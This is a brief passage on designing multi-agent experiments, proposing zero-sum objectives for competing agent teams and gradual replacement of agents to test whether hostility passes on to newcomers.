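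The agents should also have objectives that remain opposed when nobody is giving them orders, for example by earning points that only one team can have. Otherwise, a truce may just mean that they noticed a mistake in their instructions. In some runs, the researchers could replace the agents one at a time, as people in long-lived groups are replaced. If the teams were still fighting after all the original members were gone, the newcomers must have picked up the hostility from their teammates or their opponents.
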